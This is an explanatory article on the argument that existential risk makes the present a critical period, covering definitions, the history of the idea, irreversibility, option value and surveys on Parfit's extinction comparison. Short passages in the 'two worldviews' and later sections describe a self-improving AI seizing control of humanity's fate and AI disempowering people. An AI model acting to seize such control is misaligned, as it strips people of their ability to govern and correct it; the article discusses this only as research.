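# Why existential risk is said to make the present a critical period: the irreversibility of extinction and the value of the lives it would prevent

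## How does the argument run, and who has made it?

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out, or will suffer some other disaster that permanently and drastically destroys its potential. Since the early 1980s, several philosophers and scientists have argued that such risks make our time a critical period in human history, and some have called it the most important period. The argument starts from the premise that humans have only recently gained the power to destroy themselves, and adds claims about how much would be lost if humanity died out and how long the danger will last.

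Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is this:

1. Human extinction is irreversible: it is a state from which there is no way back.
2. Extinction would be astronomically bad, because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives.
3. The probability of extinction is unusually high now, and people alive now can lower it.
4. If humanity survives the coming period, the danger will fall and stay low.
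5. So the present is exceptionally consequential.

Nearly all versions share premises 1 and 2. Neither refers to a particular time, so someone in the year 1000 could have asserted both. Premises 3 and 4 tie the argument to a period by specifying when the danger begins and ends. A writer for the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, summarises these two premises by saying that humanity could not annihilate itself until very recently, and that in a few centuries it may no longer be able to, if people have begun to spread out among the stars by then.

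The argument combines the size of the loss with its probability by using *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a charity can either save 1,000 people for certain or spend the same money on a project with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, and that survival would mean 10 billion future lives (all these figures are invented). The first option has an expected value of 1,000 lives. The extinction project has an expected value of 0.000001 × 10 billion, or 10,000 lives. By this measure the project is ten times better, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. This kind of reasoning underlies the *astronomical value thesis*, the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical expected value.

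### What counts as an existential catastrophe

*Extinction* is the death of all human beings with no descendants left. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out that the eventual heat death of the universe will end humanity whatever anyone does, so the catastrophe must be *premature* extinction. She adds that it would not be a disaster in itself if our descendants evolved into a different species or lived on other planets, provided they had the intelligence and sentience that make human beings matter so much.

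People who study these risks also worry about outcomes that leave survivors, and Greaves gives three examples. A nuclear war or a pandemic might reduce humanity to a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never re-emerging. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most future people live very badly. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support at any one time, without hastening extinction. In each case the future contains far less total wellbeing than it could have had, because there are fewer people or because their lives are worse. On that measure such outcomes can be about as bad as extinction, so they count as existential catastrophes too.

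Most definitions in the literature express this with the word "potential". Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularised the term "existential risk", defined it in 2013 as the risk of premature extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of intelligent life's potential for desirable development. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord shortened this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He saw no need to mention extinction separately, since an extinct humanity has no potential.

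Greaves argues that humanity's potential can't be defined as the value of the best future still possible. She imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1 percent chance of falling. The best possible future is still open, so by that definition humanity has lost no potential, yet the takeover is surely a catastrophe. She also considers defining potential as how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. This fails because many of the feared scenarios, including a permanent dictatorship, are frightening because nobody expects humanity to follow the best course in them.

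Her own proposal goes back to expected value. Let E be the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) its expected value if some event C were to happen, and E(X) its expected value if humanity went extinct at once and without pain. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where α is some large fraction; Greaves suggests that 90 percent would do, and 50 percent would also be reasonable. In words, the event must destroy a large part of what immediate extinction would destroy. To see how the test treats the shaky dictatorship, let E be 100 and E(X) be 0, and let the future be worth 5 if the regime lasts and 100 if it falls (invented numbers again). E(C) is then 0.99 × 5 plus 0.01 × 100, or 5.95. The takeover has cost about 94 of the 100 units, and it passes the test at either value of α.

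Greaves imagines a dictatorship that is secretly permanent, whose subjects hope to overthrow it until they learn the truth. Their discovery makes the future look much bleaker, but it does no harm, because the takeover had already done the damage. So E(C) should measure only what the event would cause, not what it would merely reveal.

The other refinement is to require that the loss be permanent. Suppose a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, torments them all and dies, after which life returns to normal. With enough victims, the drop in expected value could match that of extinction. Because no real-world worry resembles this case, Greaves allows that one might want to require permanence, as Bostrom does. An *existential catastrophe* is then extinction, or another event that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential, and an *existential risk* is a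 risk of such a catastrophe.

This approach uses extinction as the standard for judging other events. Greaves acknowledges that the definition therefore picks out terrible events only if premature extinction is terrible, which she assumes for simplicity. Someone who rejects that assumption can still regard a permanent world dictatorship as a catastrophe, but will need a different standard for calling it one.

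### Where the argument came from

The idea that humanity might vanish, and take something irreplaceable with it, is fairly recent. According to *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, a Hear This Idea article based on an interview with the historian of ideas, thinkers for most of Western history assumed that the universe could not lose value overall. They variously believed that God would not permit it, that other worlds were inhabited, or that everything that had perished would return. Immanuel Kant was ready to bet all he owned that at least one visible planet had inhabitants. Religious prophecies of the end of the world fit this outlook, since they promised a judgement and usually an afterlife, whereas extinction has no purpose and nobody lives on after it. Fossils of extinct species, and later the failure to find signs of life in space, weakened the belief that value could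 not be lost. In 1874 the philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that letting humanity die out would be, for a utilitarian, the greatest of conceivable crimes.

The journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) brought most of the present argument together in *The fate of the Earth*. The book began as a series of articles in the *New Yorker* that February. By July, Jeff McMahan (1982), in *The End of the Future*, was crediting the articles with doing much to inspire the American campaign against the nuclear arms race. Schell argued that a nuclear war might kill everyone, though he listed several reasons for thinking that it would not. He held that the possibility was enough for his argument, because if humanity lost the gamble "neither we nor anyone else will ever get another chance".

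Schell also distinguished the deaths of everyone alive from the loss of all future generations, which people tend to treat as a single loss. To show the difference, he imagined a substance that sterilises everyone but does no other harm. It would shorten nobody's life, but humanity would gradually die out. He added that no earlier generation had had the power to decide whether the species survived.

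Schell's argument includes irreversibility, the loss of future lives and a new danger. He did not promise that the danger would pass on its own, and he thought technical measures alone could never end it. He imagined a world council that destroys all nuclear weapons, then the factories that make them, then the factories that make those factories, and finally the blueprints. People could still rebuild everything within a few decades, because the danger comes from knowledge of basic physics, which nobody can take back.

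A year later the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe*, estimated the size of the loss. New studies suggested that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could darken and chill the whole planet, so that the extinction of humanity "cannot be excluded". Sagan argued that the loss should include the people who would never come into existence, in reply to commentators who had said that the step from several hundred million deaths to everyone's death was only one order of magnitude. If the population held steady, lives averaged about 100 years and humanity lasted some ten million years, which he took as typical for a successful species, about 500 trillion people would be still to come. The stakes would then be a million times greater for extinction than for a war that killed hundreds of millions. He also mentioned culture, science and the efforts of past generations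 as measures of what extinction would undo.

In 1994, Sagan expressed the idea that the danger might be a passing phase. He wrote that on many worlds, intelligence might evolve, invent science, and quickly acquire the power to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations set limits on what they may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Sagan was describing planets in general, but readers could easily see that he had Earth in mind.

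Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher at Oxford, made the claim about our own time most directly, and William MacAskill (2020) collected his remarks in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit wrote that the next few centuries "will be the most important in human history". In the book's final pages, *How both human history, and the history of ethics* (Parfit, 1984), he compared a war that kills nearly everyone with a war that kills everyone, and concluded that destroying mankind would be much worse than most people think.

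In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit wrote the sentence that gave this idea its common name: "We live during the hinge of history." He wrote that the world had never changed so fast, and that if people acted wisely over the next few centuries, humanity would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period". In a 2015 talk in Oxford, he argued that if there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, ours may be the most critical period in the history of the universe. Only human beings could then give rise to a galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years, and he warned that "we could blow it".

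MacAskill finds that Parfit simply asserts in his published work that the present is a critical period, and gives only one reason for it in the 2015 talk. Parfit's reason is that humanity could meet a sudden end in various ways, the simplest being a very large asteroid. Once people have settled other parts of space, no one such disaster can kill them all, so that period will be less critical. In a passage from the third volume of *On What Matters* that Hear This Idea quotes, Parfit similarly writes that our descendants or successors could end these risks by spreading through the galaxy.

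Bostrom had meanwhile turned existential risk into a research subject. He published a definition in the early 2000s and later estimated future populations far larger than Sagan's. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) is the fullest account of the present as a dangerous period. According to Hear This Idea's summary, Ord dates the start of this period to the Trinity test of 1945, the first detonation of a nuclear device. He argues that humanity's power to destroy has outgrown its wisdom, and that the danger will last as long as this gap does.

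### Two worldviews

MacAskill argues that the hinge claim is probably false, but he knows of two worldviews that could lead someone to it. Both are impartial, giving no extra weight to our own time or concerns. Both are also versions of *longtermism*, the view that what we ought to do depends largely, or even chiefly, on the far-future effects of our actions. They assume that civilisation might last for billions of years and settle an immense number of solar systems, so nearly all expected value lies in the future.

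He calls one of them the Time of Perils view, after Sagan. It holds that humanity entered a period of unusually high extinction risk with the invention of nuclear weapons, and that synthetic biology will soon add pathogens able to kill the entire world population. On this view, within a few centuries either wisdom will catch up with technology, or people will live on several planets and civilisation will be less fragile. MacAskill stresses the word "unusually", because if the risk is going to be even higher in some later century, that century may matter more than ours. If the risk stays high for ever, humanity cannot expect a long future, and most of the reason for protecting that future disappears. For the present to be critical, people must also be able to do an unusual amount to reduce the risk, since a danger that nobody can reduce gives no guidance on how to act.

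The Value Lock-In view holds that a coming technology will let whoever is alive when it arrives keep their values in force indefinitely. *Lock-in* means that values or power become fixed for a very long time while humanity survives, so the view does not depend on extinction. MacAskill takes his main example from Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who identify the key technology as artificial intelligence more capable than human beings. A system able to improve its own intelligence might use each gain to make the next, and within days or weeks surpass the rest of humanity combined. It could then control the fate of the human species and every resource in the accessible universe. If its makers had managed to align it with human values, human preferences would determine how it used that control. In either case, a single transition would determine everything that follows. Like the argument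 from extinction, this view involves an irreversible step and an immense future at stake, but it dates the critical moment by the arrival of the technology, which may still be some way off.

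## Is human extinction irreversible, and what does that show?

A state is irreversible if there is no way out of it. Taken literally, this definition covers too much. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that time runs in one direction, so every loss is irreversible in some sense. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he'll never have that afternoon again. But he can work tomorrow, and that may be all his employer wants.

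Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes two ways a loss can be beyond repair. Either nobody can restore the earlier state, or people can do something but it isn't enough. Applied to extinction, this distinction gives two claims, that humanity could not come back and that nothing else could make up for the loss. The first kind of claim can be true while the second is false. For example, a house that burns down is gone for good, but its owners may live just as happily in another one.

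### Could humanity come back?

In 2024, scientists stored the full human genome on a crystal disc that can survive for billions of years. According to the University of Southampton's *Human genome stored on ‘everlasting’ memory crystal* (2024), they hope the disc could provide a blueprint for bringing humanity back from extinction, "should science allow".

After extinction, no human beings would be left to use the disc that stores our genome. Smithsonian magazine's *In Case Humans Go Extinct, This Memory Crystal Will Store Our Genome* describes it as an instruction manual for future species. They would have to find the disc, read it, want human beings around, and then turn the information into a person. Peter Kazansky, who leads the Southampton team, explains in WordlessTech's *Human Genome stored on a '5D memory crystal'* that scientists can already synthesise the genetic material of simple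 organisms and put it into an existing cell to create a living specimen. Creating a human being would be much harder, since there would be no human cells left, no mothers, and nobody to bring up the children.

An automated nursery that could do all this unaided would make extinction reversible, but nobody has built one. The disc alone only makes it conceivable that another intelligent species could recreate us. Adding "without help from another species" would make the first claim exact. The recreated people would have our genes but none of our languages, institutions or memories, so much of what we lost would still be missing.

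### Could something else take humanity's place?

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom considers whether another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after human extinction, in the billion or so years before the expanding sun makes the planet too hot. He thinks this is conceivable but "very far from certain". Many of the disasters that could kill all humans would also kill the great apes and our other close relatives, which would make the evolution of such a species less likely. He adds that a new species might be intelligent and still lack the qualities we have reason to value.

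MacAskill is more optimistic. In a forum comment, he says that if, for example, a biological catastrophe killed everyone, technologically capable life would probably evolve again while the Earth remained habitable. Partly for this reason, he gives a less than 1 percent chance that some event by 2100 will prevent Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. Neither he nor Bostrom offers a calculation. We know of only one species that has developed advanced technology, so it is hard to say how often evolution would produce another.

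Even if MacAskill is right, human beings would still be extinct. The new species would affect only how much value is lost. Suppose that a successor would arise with probability *r*, and that its future would be worth a fraction *f* of what humanity's would have been. The expected loss from extinction is then 1 − *rf* of the value of humanity's future. If *r* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.8 (invented figures), the loss is 60 percent of what it would be without a successor. If both are 0.9, it is 19 percent. To reduce the loss to a thousandth, a successor would have to be almost certain to arise, and its future would have to be almost exactly as valuable as humanity's. So someone who thinks the loss would be astronomical can accept that a successor is quite likely without changing their mind.

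Intelligent life on other planets would probably make less difference. Parfit, as MacAskill quotes him, thought it "fairly likely" that there is none in the observable universe. If he was wrong, those distant civilisations and most of their value would exist whether or not humanity survived. They would make up for our absence only to the extent that they used the stars and planets that humans would otherwise have settled, and did as well with them. A new intelligent species on Earth, by contrast, might never evolve while humans occupied the planet. People who care chiefly that intelligence exists somewhere can take more comfort from aliens than people who add up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives.

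Humanity might also produce its own successors. Greaves points out that gradual evolution into a different species need not be a disaster, and Bostrom suggests that permanently ruling out such a transformation might be an existential catastrophe.

It's harder to judge artificial successors that take over against our will. MacAskill thinks that the human species survives in most scenarios where AI disempowers humanity, and that AI still spreads to the stars in essentially all of them. He concludes that AI safety is about who should guide the long-term future, not whether there will be one. If the machines did kill everyone, their later achievements would not bring anyone back. Whether those achievements made up for any of the loss would depend on what the machines were like, in particular whether they had experiences and whether those experiences were good. Like the other candidates, artificial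 successors cast doubt on the second claim but not the first.

### How is the collapse of civilisation different?

The survivors of a collapse can rebuild, and history gives some reason to expect that they would. People in several parts of the world invented agriculture independently, so it probably didn't depend on a rare accident. The industrial revolution came roughly 10,000 years after the first farms, a short time for a species hundreds of thousands of years old. The evidence about industry is weaker, since it arose only once and then spread. But survivors would also have the tools, materials and written knowledge left behind by industrial civilisation, which no earlier farmers had.

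The main doubt about recovering from a collapse is whether enough natural resources would remain. Jeremy Lent, in *Reweaving Society's Fabric*, quotes the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who argued that once coal, oil and high-grade metal ores are gone, no species can climb from primitive conditions to high technology. Hoyle called it "a one-shot affair". Lent fears that a collapse would therefore leave our descendants in agrarian life forever. But large coal deposits remain, some of them near the surface, and survivors could recover much of the metal from the ruins. Rebuilding would be far from impossible, though it might well be slower and dirtier the second time.

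MacAskill has put the chance of eventually regaining today's technology at well over 95 percent, even after a catastrophe that killed 99.9 percent of people and left about 8 million. This is his considered judgement, with no record of comparable collapses to check it against. Survivors might also die out before they could rebuild. Bostrom (2002) notes in *Existential Risks* that people living in stone-age conditions may or may not be more resilient to extinction than other animals. He later classified both a permanent collapse and an endless series of collapses as existential catastrophes.

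The forum post *Fruit picking as an existential risk* compares the Earth's resources to an apple tree. A comment on the post argues that eating the low-hanging apples makes it harder to rebuild the tall ladders, but that people who have rebuilt them are fine.

In December 2025, MacAskill gave a reason to doubt that they would be fine. He argued that if humanity survived the transition to superintelligent AI but was later set back by a century or more, it might have to go through the "time of perils" again. A nuclear war or a pandemic might destroy the AI systems, along with most of what people knew about making them safe. Digital files decay without power and maintenance, and most of the few experts would probably die. Survivors would be unlikely to have the instruments needed to read more durable media, such as Southampton-style quartz crystals. Their descendants would eventually develop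 advanced AI again and face the problem of controlling it almost from the beginning. MacAskill calls this extra danger *Sisyphus risk*, after the man in Greek myth who had to keep pushing the same boulder up a hill.

His basic model needs only two numbers. Let *p* be the probability of an existential catastrophe during one passage through the dangerous period. Let *q* be the probability that a civilisation that gets through then suffers a setback and has to start again. If there can be only one setback, and the second passage is as dangerous as the first, the total risk is

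*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *p*.

MacAskill takes a rough figure of 17 percent for *p* from Ord and supposes that *q* is 10 percent. The second term is then 0.83 × 0.1 × 0.17, so the possibility of a setback adds about 1.4 percentage points. If setbacks can happen repeatedly, the total is *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*) × *q*). With *p* at 10 percent and *q* at 50 percent, the total is about 18 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as *q* approaches 1.

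The model treats the outcome of each passage as independent of the others. One reader objected that the outcome might instead be the same every time, without anyone knowing which outcome it is. Perhaps the problem of controlling AI can be solved with the methods people would try, in which case a civilisation that has solved it once will solve it again. MacAskill agreed that this lowers the risk from AI in a rerun, but he thought the danger from engineered pathogens was closer to being independent each time.

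Collapse can therefore add to the risk of extinction even if recovery is nearly certain. Even so, people who recover from a collapse can try again, which is impossible after extinction.

### No learning from the mistake

Societies have learned to cope with epidemics, wars and floods largely by living through them. Bostrom argues that nobody can deal with existential risks in this way, because waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it only works if somebody survives. People instead have to foresee new threats and pay for precautions, often without finding out whether the threat was real.

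Bostrom's example is the first atomic explosion, which some people had worried might set fire to the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but he counts it as an existential risk at the time because people had to decide based on what they knew then.

Bostrom's point applies most strictly to the final disaster itself, because people can still learn from smaller versions of it. In his example, small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the probability of one large enough to destroy the species. But he says that most of the serious risks have no precedent of any kind.

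### The value of keeping the choice open

The chance to learn more can also be a reason to delay an irreversible step. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about wilderness in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered land that could be developed or preserved, when the benefits of preserving it were uncertain. If the owner develops it now, she can't restore the wilderness if she later learns that it was worth more, but if she preserves it and learns that it was worth less, she can still develop it.

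Arrow and Fisher showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should place a higher value on preservation than one who ignores that prospect. This holds even for someone who has no dislike of risk and cares only about expected value. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect".

Economists now call the extra value *quasi-option value*. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and notes that it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. A related idea developed separately in investment theory, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the two are connected. According to Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, quasi-option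 value is the value of learning on the assumption that one preserves, while the investment version is the net value of preserving when one will learn.

The same reasoning applies to humanity if extinction is the irreversible step. Give extinction a value of 0. Suppose that humanity's continued existence will turn out to be worth either +100 or −60, with equal probability, and that people will later learn which. (Whether the future is likely to be good on balance is a separate question.) If nobody could ever stop, continuing would have an expected value of

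0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−60) = 20.

Now suppose that people could stop at 0 if the news was bad. They would keep the good future and avoid the bad one, so continuing would be worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50.

The additional 30 is the quasi-option value. It depends on people both learning whether the future is bad and being able to act on what they learn. If they would learn this but could not stop, continuing would still be worth 20. It would also be worth 20 if they could stop but learned nothing, because they would carry on, since 20 is better than 0.

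The ability to stop can even change which choice is better. If the bad future were worth −140, continuing with no way to stop would have an expected value of −20, and ending humanity now would look better. With a way to stop, continuing would still have an expected value of 50.

All this depends on extinction being irreversible. If it were reversible, ending humanity now would also be worth 50 in the first example, because somebody could restart it on hearing good news. So even people unsure whether humanity's future will be good seem to have a reason to keep it going for now, provided that later people would know more and act on it. MacAskill makes a similar calculation about passing on resources. If we have a 60 percent chance of using them correctly, a later person has an 80 percent chance, and a correct decision is worth 1 unit, we should give up as much as 0.2 units to let that person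 decide.

But the forum post *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues that later people probably wouldn't choose better in the worst futures. People in a terrible world are unlikely to have the ability or the motivation to reflect carefully and agree to end it. If they had both, the world would probably not be so terrible. The post quotes *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, in which Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the same objection to letting future agents decide whether to settle space. They think that most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would decide worse than we could now. Lock-in would have the same effect, since a regime that has permanently fixed its values won't end itself in response to evidence that its future is bad. And if people had already spread across space, distance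 might prevent them from acting together even if they wanted to.

In the example, let *s* be the probability that people in the bad future would actually stop. Continuing is then worth 20 + 30*s*. If *s* is 1 in 10, that gives 23, so nearly all of the extra value has gone. People in the good future might also stop by mistake. If there were a 1 in 10 chance of that too, continuing would be worth

0.5 × 0.9 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.9 × (−60) = 18,

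which is less than if nobody had been able to stop at all.

This objection seems right, but it has limits. It removes most of the insurance against the futures people fear most, but leaves some value in keeping humanity going. One writer whom the post quotes at length accepts that our descendants will know more and that this raises the importance of preventing extinction, though not overwhelmingly. The post recommends putting some effort into making the future better if humanity survives. It doesn't recommend making extinction more likely.

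### Why irreversibility doesn't tell us how bad extinction would be

The option value in the example came from the figures of +100 and −60. Dividing both by 100 makes continuing worth 0.2 without a way to stop and 0.5 with one. The option is then worth a hundredth as much, although giving it up is just as irreversible as before.

Precautions can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD points out that a policy's costs may be as impossible to recover as the benefits it protects, and Sunstein notes that delaying an oil project for five years causes an irreversible loss of its own. He finds a second idea of irreversibility in environmental ethics, where calling a loss irreversible means that the thing lost was different in kind from anything that might replace it. He thinks this idea fits the extinction of an endangered species best, and it seems to fit human extinction as well. But he adds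 that being irreplaceable in this way does not make something infinitely valuable.

Bostrom's classification of risks separates these questions. He calls a risk "terminal" if it would destroy its victims or cripple them irreversibly, and a risk to one person can be terminal. An existential risk must also be global. When one person dies, nobody can bring her back or really take her place, so both of the claims about humanity are also true of a single death.

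## Is killing everyone far worse than killing almost everyone?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which difference is greater. He believed that most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99 percent war, but he thought the difference between that war and extinction was "very much greater".

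Parfit's reason was the length of the history that might still lie ahead. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If this possible history were a single day, less than a second of it would have passed. Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would object to the loss of so much happiness. People who see little value in the mere sum of happiness, and care more about science, art and progress towards a just world, would object because they expect the greatest achievements of these kinds to come in future centuries.

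### Why the answer depends on the future

With about 8 billion people alive, the 99 percent war would kill 7.92 billion and leave 80 million. Killing the survivors too would add 80 million deaths. If only deaths mattered, the step from peace to the 99 percent war would be 99 times as bad as the step from that war to extinction. The second step can be worse only if something is lost besides the last 80 million people, and on Parfit's view that is everything their descendants would have had.

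Extinction can be the greater step even if the future it prevents isn't very long. Suppose that each future life counts as much as a present one, and that the survivors of the 99 percent war are certain to rebuild. The step from that war to extinction is then worse than the step from peace to the war if the survivors would have had more than 7.84 billion descendants. Even a population that stayed at 80 million, with each person living for 80 years, would produce that many in about 7,800 years. For the second step to be *very much* greater, as Parfit claims, the future would have to be longer or more populous. With the 500 trillion future people that Sagan estimated, the second step would be about 63,000 times as bad as the first.

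These figures assume that the survivors would rebuild. Let *r* be the probability that they do, and *F* the number of people who would live afterwards. For simplicity, suppose that the future population is negligible if they fail. The 99 percent war then causes 7.92 billion deaths and the expected loss of (1 − *r*) × *F* future lives. Killing the survivors adds 80 million deaths and the loss of the remaining *r* × *F*. If *F* is enormous, the deaths hardly affect the comparison, and killing the survivors is about *r* / (1 − *r*) times as bad as the 99 percent war.

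If *r* is 95 percent, that makes it 19 times as bad. If *r* is 50 percent, the two steps are about equally bad, and if it is any lower, the 99 percent war accounts for most of the loss, however long the future might have been. MacAskill, who thinks recovery very likely even after a worse catastrophe, can therefore agree with Parfit. Someone who expects the survivors to fail could share all of Parfit's values and still disagree with his answer. (People who never rebuilt industry might still have descendants for a very long time, which would shift the comparison back in Parfit's favour.)

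### What people answer

Parfit gave no evidence for his belief about what most people think. In *Psychology of existential risk*, Schubert (2018) treats that belief as a psychological hypothesis, separate from Parfit's own ethical view. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) set out to test it.

They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 percent said it would. On a seven-point scale, these participants felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent extinction (6.0 on average). They also leaned towards thinking that funding this work is more important than funding areas such as education and health care (5.4).

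In the main experiment, the researchers randomly divided 1,251 British participants into five groups. The control group ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100 percent. Participants who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying, or between 80 and 100 percent dying. Schubert and colleagues define finding extinction "uniquely bad" as choosing the second difference.

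The researchers had replaced Parfit's "peace", which has pleasant associations, with "no catastrophe", and left out nuclear war because they saw no need to specify it. They also lowered the death toll from 99 to 80 percent to make it more plausible that humanity could recover. With 8 billion people alive, the first 80 percent is 6.4 billion deaths and the last 20 percent is 1.6 billion, a ratio of 4 to 1 instead of Parfit's 99 to 1. This should make it easier to find extinction uniquely bad.

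Even so, most people did not find extinction uniquely bad. In the British control group, 83 percent gave the expected ranking, and only 23 percent of those (50 out of 213) found extinction uniquely bad. The other four groups read altered versions of the scenario, and the researchers repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans. They also gave two of the versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows what percentage of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

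| Version of the scenario | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people (control) | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Catastrophe sterilises people | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Control, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Control, with a very long and very good future if humanity survives | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

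So Parfit was right about public opinion, at least in these samples. But we can't tell from these answers how much people value the future. Someone might think that losing the future is as bad as another 4 billion deaths. They would then consider the last step as bad as 5.6 billion deaths, which is still less than 6.4 billion, so they would give the same answer as someone who thinks the lost future doesn't matter at all. An economics paper, *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), calls it intuitive that extinction is a greater loss than all the individual lives combined, since humanity's history, heritage and future would be lost too. A person can believe this and still answer with the majority. And someone who finds extinction uniquely bad may think the last step is only slightly worse than the first, which is far from Parfit's view.

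### Why most people disagree with Parfit

Schubert and colleagues altered the scenarios to find out why people answer as they do. They suspected that people feel strongly for the victims and therefore focus on the immediate deaths, which are almost as numerous in near-extinction. If so, people should answer differently when the victims are animals. The researchers chose zebras because losing them, unlike losing pigs or dogs, would have little effect on humans. The share who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 23 to 44 percent in Britain and from 19 to 35 percent in the United States.

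The sterilisation scenario resembles Schell's thought experiment, in which everyone loses the ability to have children but nobody dies early. In Britain, this scenario doubled the share of people who agreed with Parfit, to 47 percent. In the United States the share rose only to 29 percent, and the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. Most people still disagreed with Parfit when the scenario involved no violent deaths, which suggests that such deaths were not their only reason for disagreeing. One possible reason is that sterility also harms people alive now, many of whom want children, and sterilising the first 80 percent would harm four times as many of them as sterilising the last 20 percent.

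Another group read the control scenario with an added paragraph, in which they were asked to remember the long-term consequences. They were told that humanity could have a long future if it avoided extinction, since it could recover even from a catastrophe that killed most people. The share rose to 50 percent in Britain and 39 percent in the United States. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people otherwise neglect the long-term consequences. That is probably part of the explanation, but this group was also told that recovery was possible, which the control scenario leaves out. Some people in the control group may have thought about the long term but doubted that the survivors would have much of a future.

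The largest change came from the scenario that the researchers call "utopia", in which humanity, if it avoids extinction, has a very long future that is better than the present in all respects, with no wars, crime or sadness. In this scenario, 77 percent of the British participants and 67 percent of the Americans found extinction uniquely bad. The researchers attribute the increase over the reminder group to the quality of the future. This fits the survey of 183 Americans, in which people who expected a better future also judged extinction to be worse (a correlation of 0.51). But unlike the reminder, the utopian scenario also states outright that humanity recovers after the 80 percent catastrophe, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. The experiment can't show how much each of these details contributed.

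Even with a utopia guaranteed, about a quarter of the British participants and a third of the Americans chose the step from no catastrophe to 80 percent. They may think it's no loss if people who would have been happy never exist. In the first survey, when the researchers asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was close to the middle of the scale.

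### Surveys since 2019

The American and student replications came from the same research team as the British study. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) returned to the subject in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, which reports five studies carried out in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024. They asked whether extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither, but did not repeat Parfit's comparison. In each of three samples, between 66 and 70 percent called extinction bad, compared with 78 percent in 2019. The earlier question had no "neither" option, so the lower figures may not reflect a change in opinion.

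Their American participants ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight issues, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. But when the researchers asked an earlier American sample about extinction on its own, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. People's priorities evidently depend a good deal on how the question is asked.

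The low ranking is weak evidence about the value of future lives. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent. With 8 billion people alive, that means 400 million expected deaths. Someone who multiplied probabilities by deaths in this way would have a strong reason to put extinction near the top of the list, even if they cared only about people alive today.

In one experiment by Coleman and colleagues, some participants first considered a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered the probability of extinction that they thought would make preventing it society's highest priority, from a median of 20 percent to 9.5 percent. But they gave preventing extinction no more priority over other issues than the control group did. In another experiment, a 10-to-15-minute lesson on expected value also made no difference to people's priorities.

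Other recent research suggests that people care about future generations but put the present first. The Conversation (2026) describes two surveys, of 1,000 American adults in total, in which people cared substantially about future generations and underestimated how much other Americans did. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) note that people agree that premature extinction would be bad, but that research consistently finds that they tend to put present generations ahead of future ones. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) likewise describe moral attitudes as typically favouring the present.

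One result suggests that people who want humanity to last are doing more than adding up future lives. In a study summarised on a research poster, Coleman asked people to choose between 1 million people at a time for 300,000 years and 1 billion people at a time for 300 years. People preferred the longer history, although the total number of people and their happiness were the same. This preference gives people a reason to dread extinction that the utilitarian calculation leaves out.

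Better evidence may come from a project on public views of human extinction, which the research institute behind ORI's *The End of the World* began in May 2025. The project includes nationally representative surveys and experiments. The institute describes the existing scientific literature as "scanty".

### Do the answers count against Parfit?

Parfit believed that most people disagreed with him, so experiments confirming this don't refute his view. They could still count against it if the majority had considered the matter carefully. Schubert and colleagues doubt that the control group's answers reflect considered views, because a short reminder changed many answers and people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

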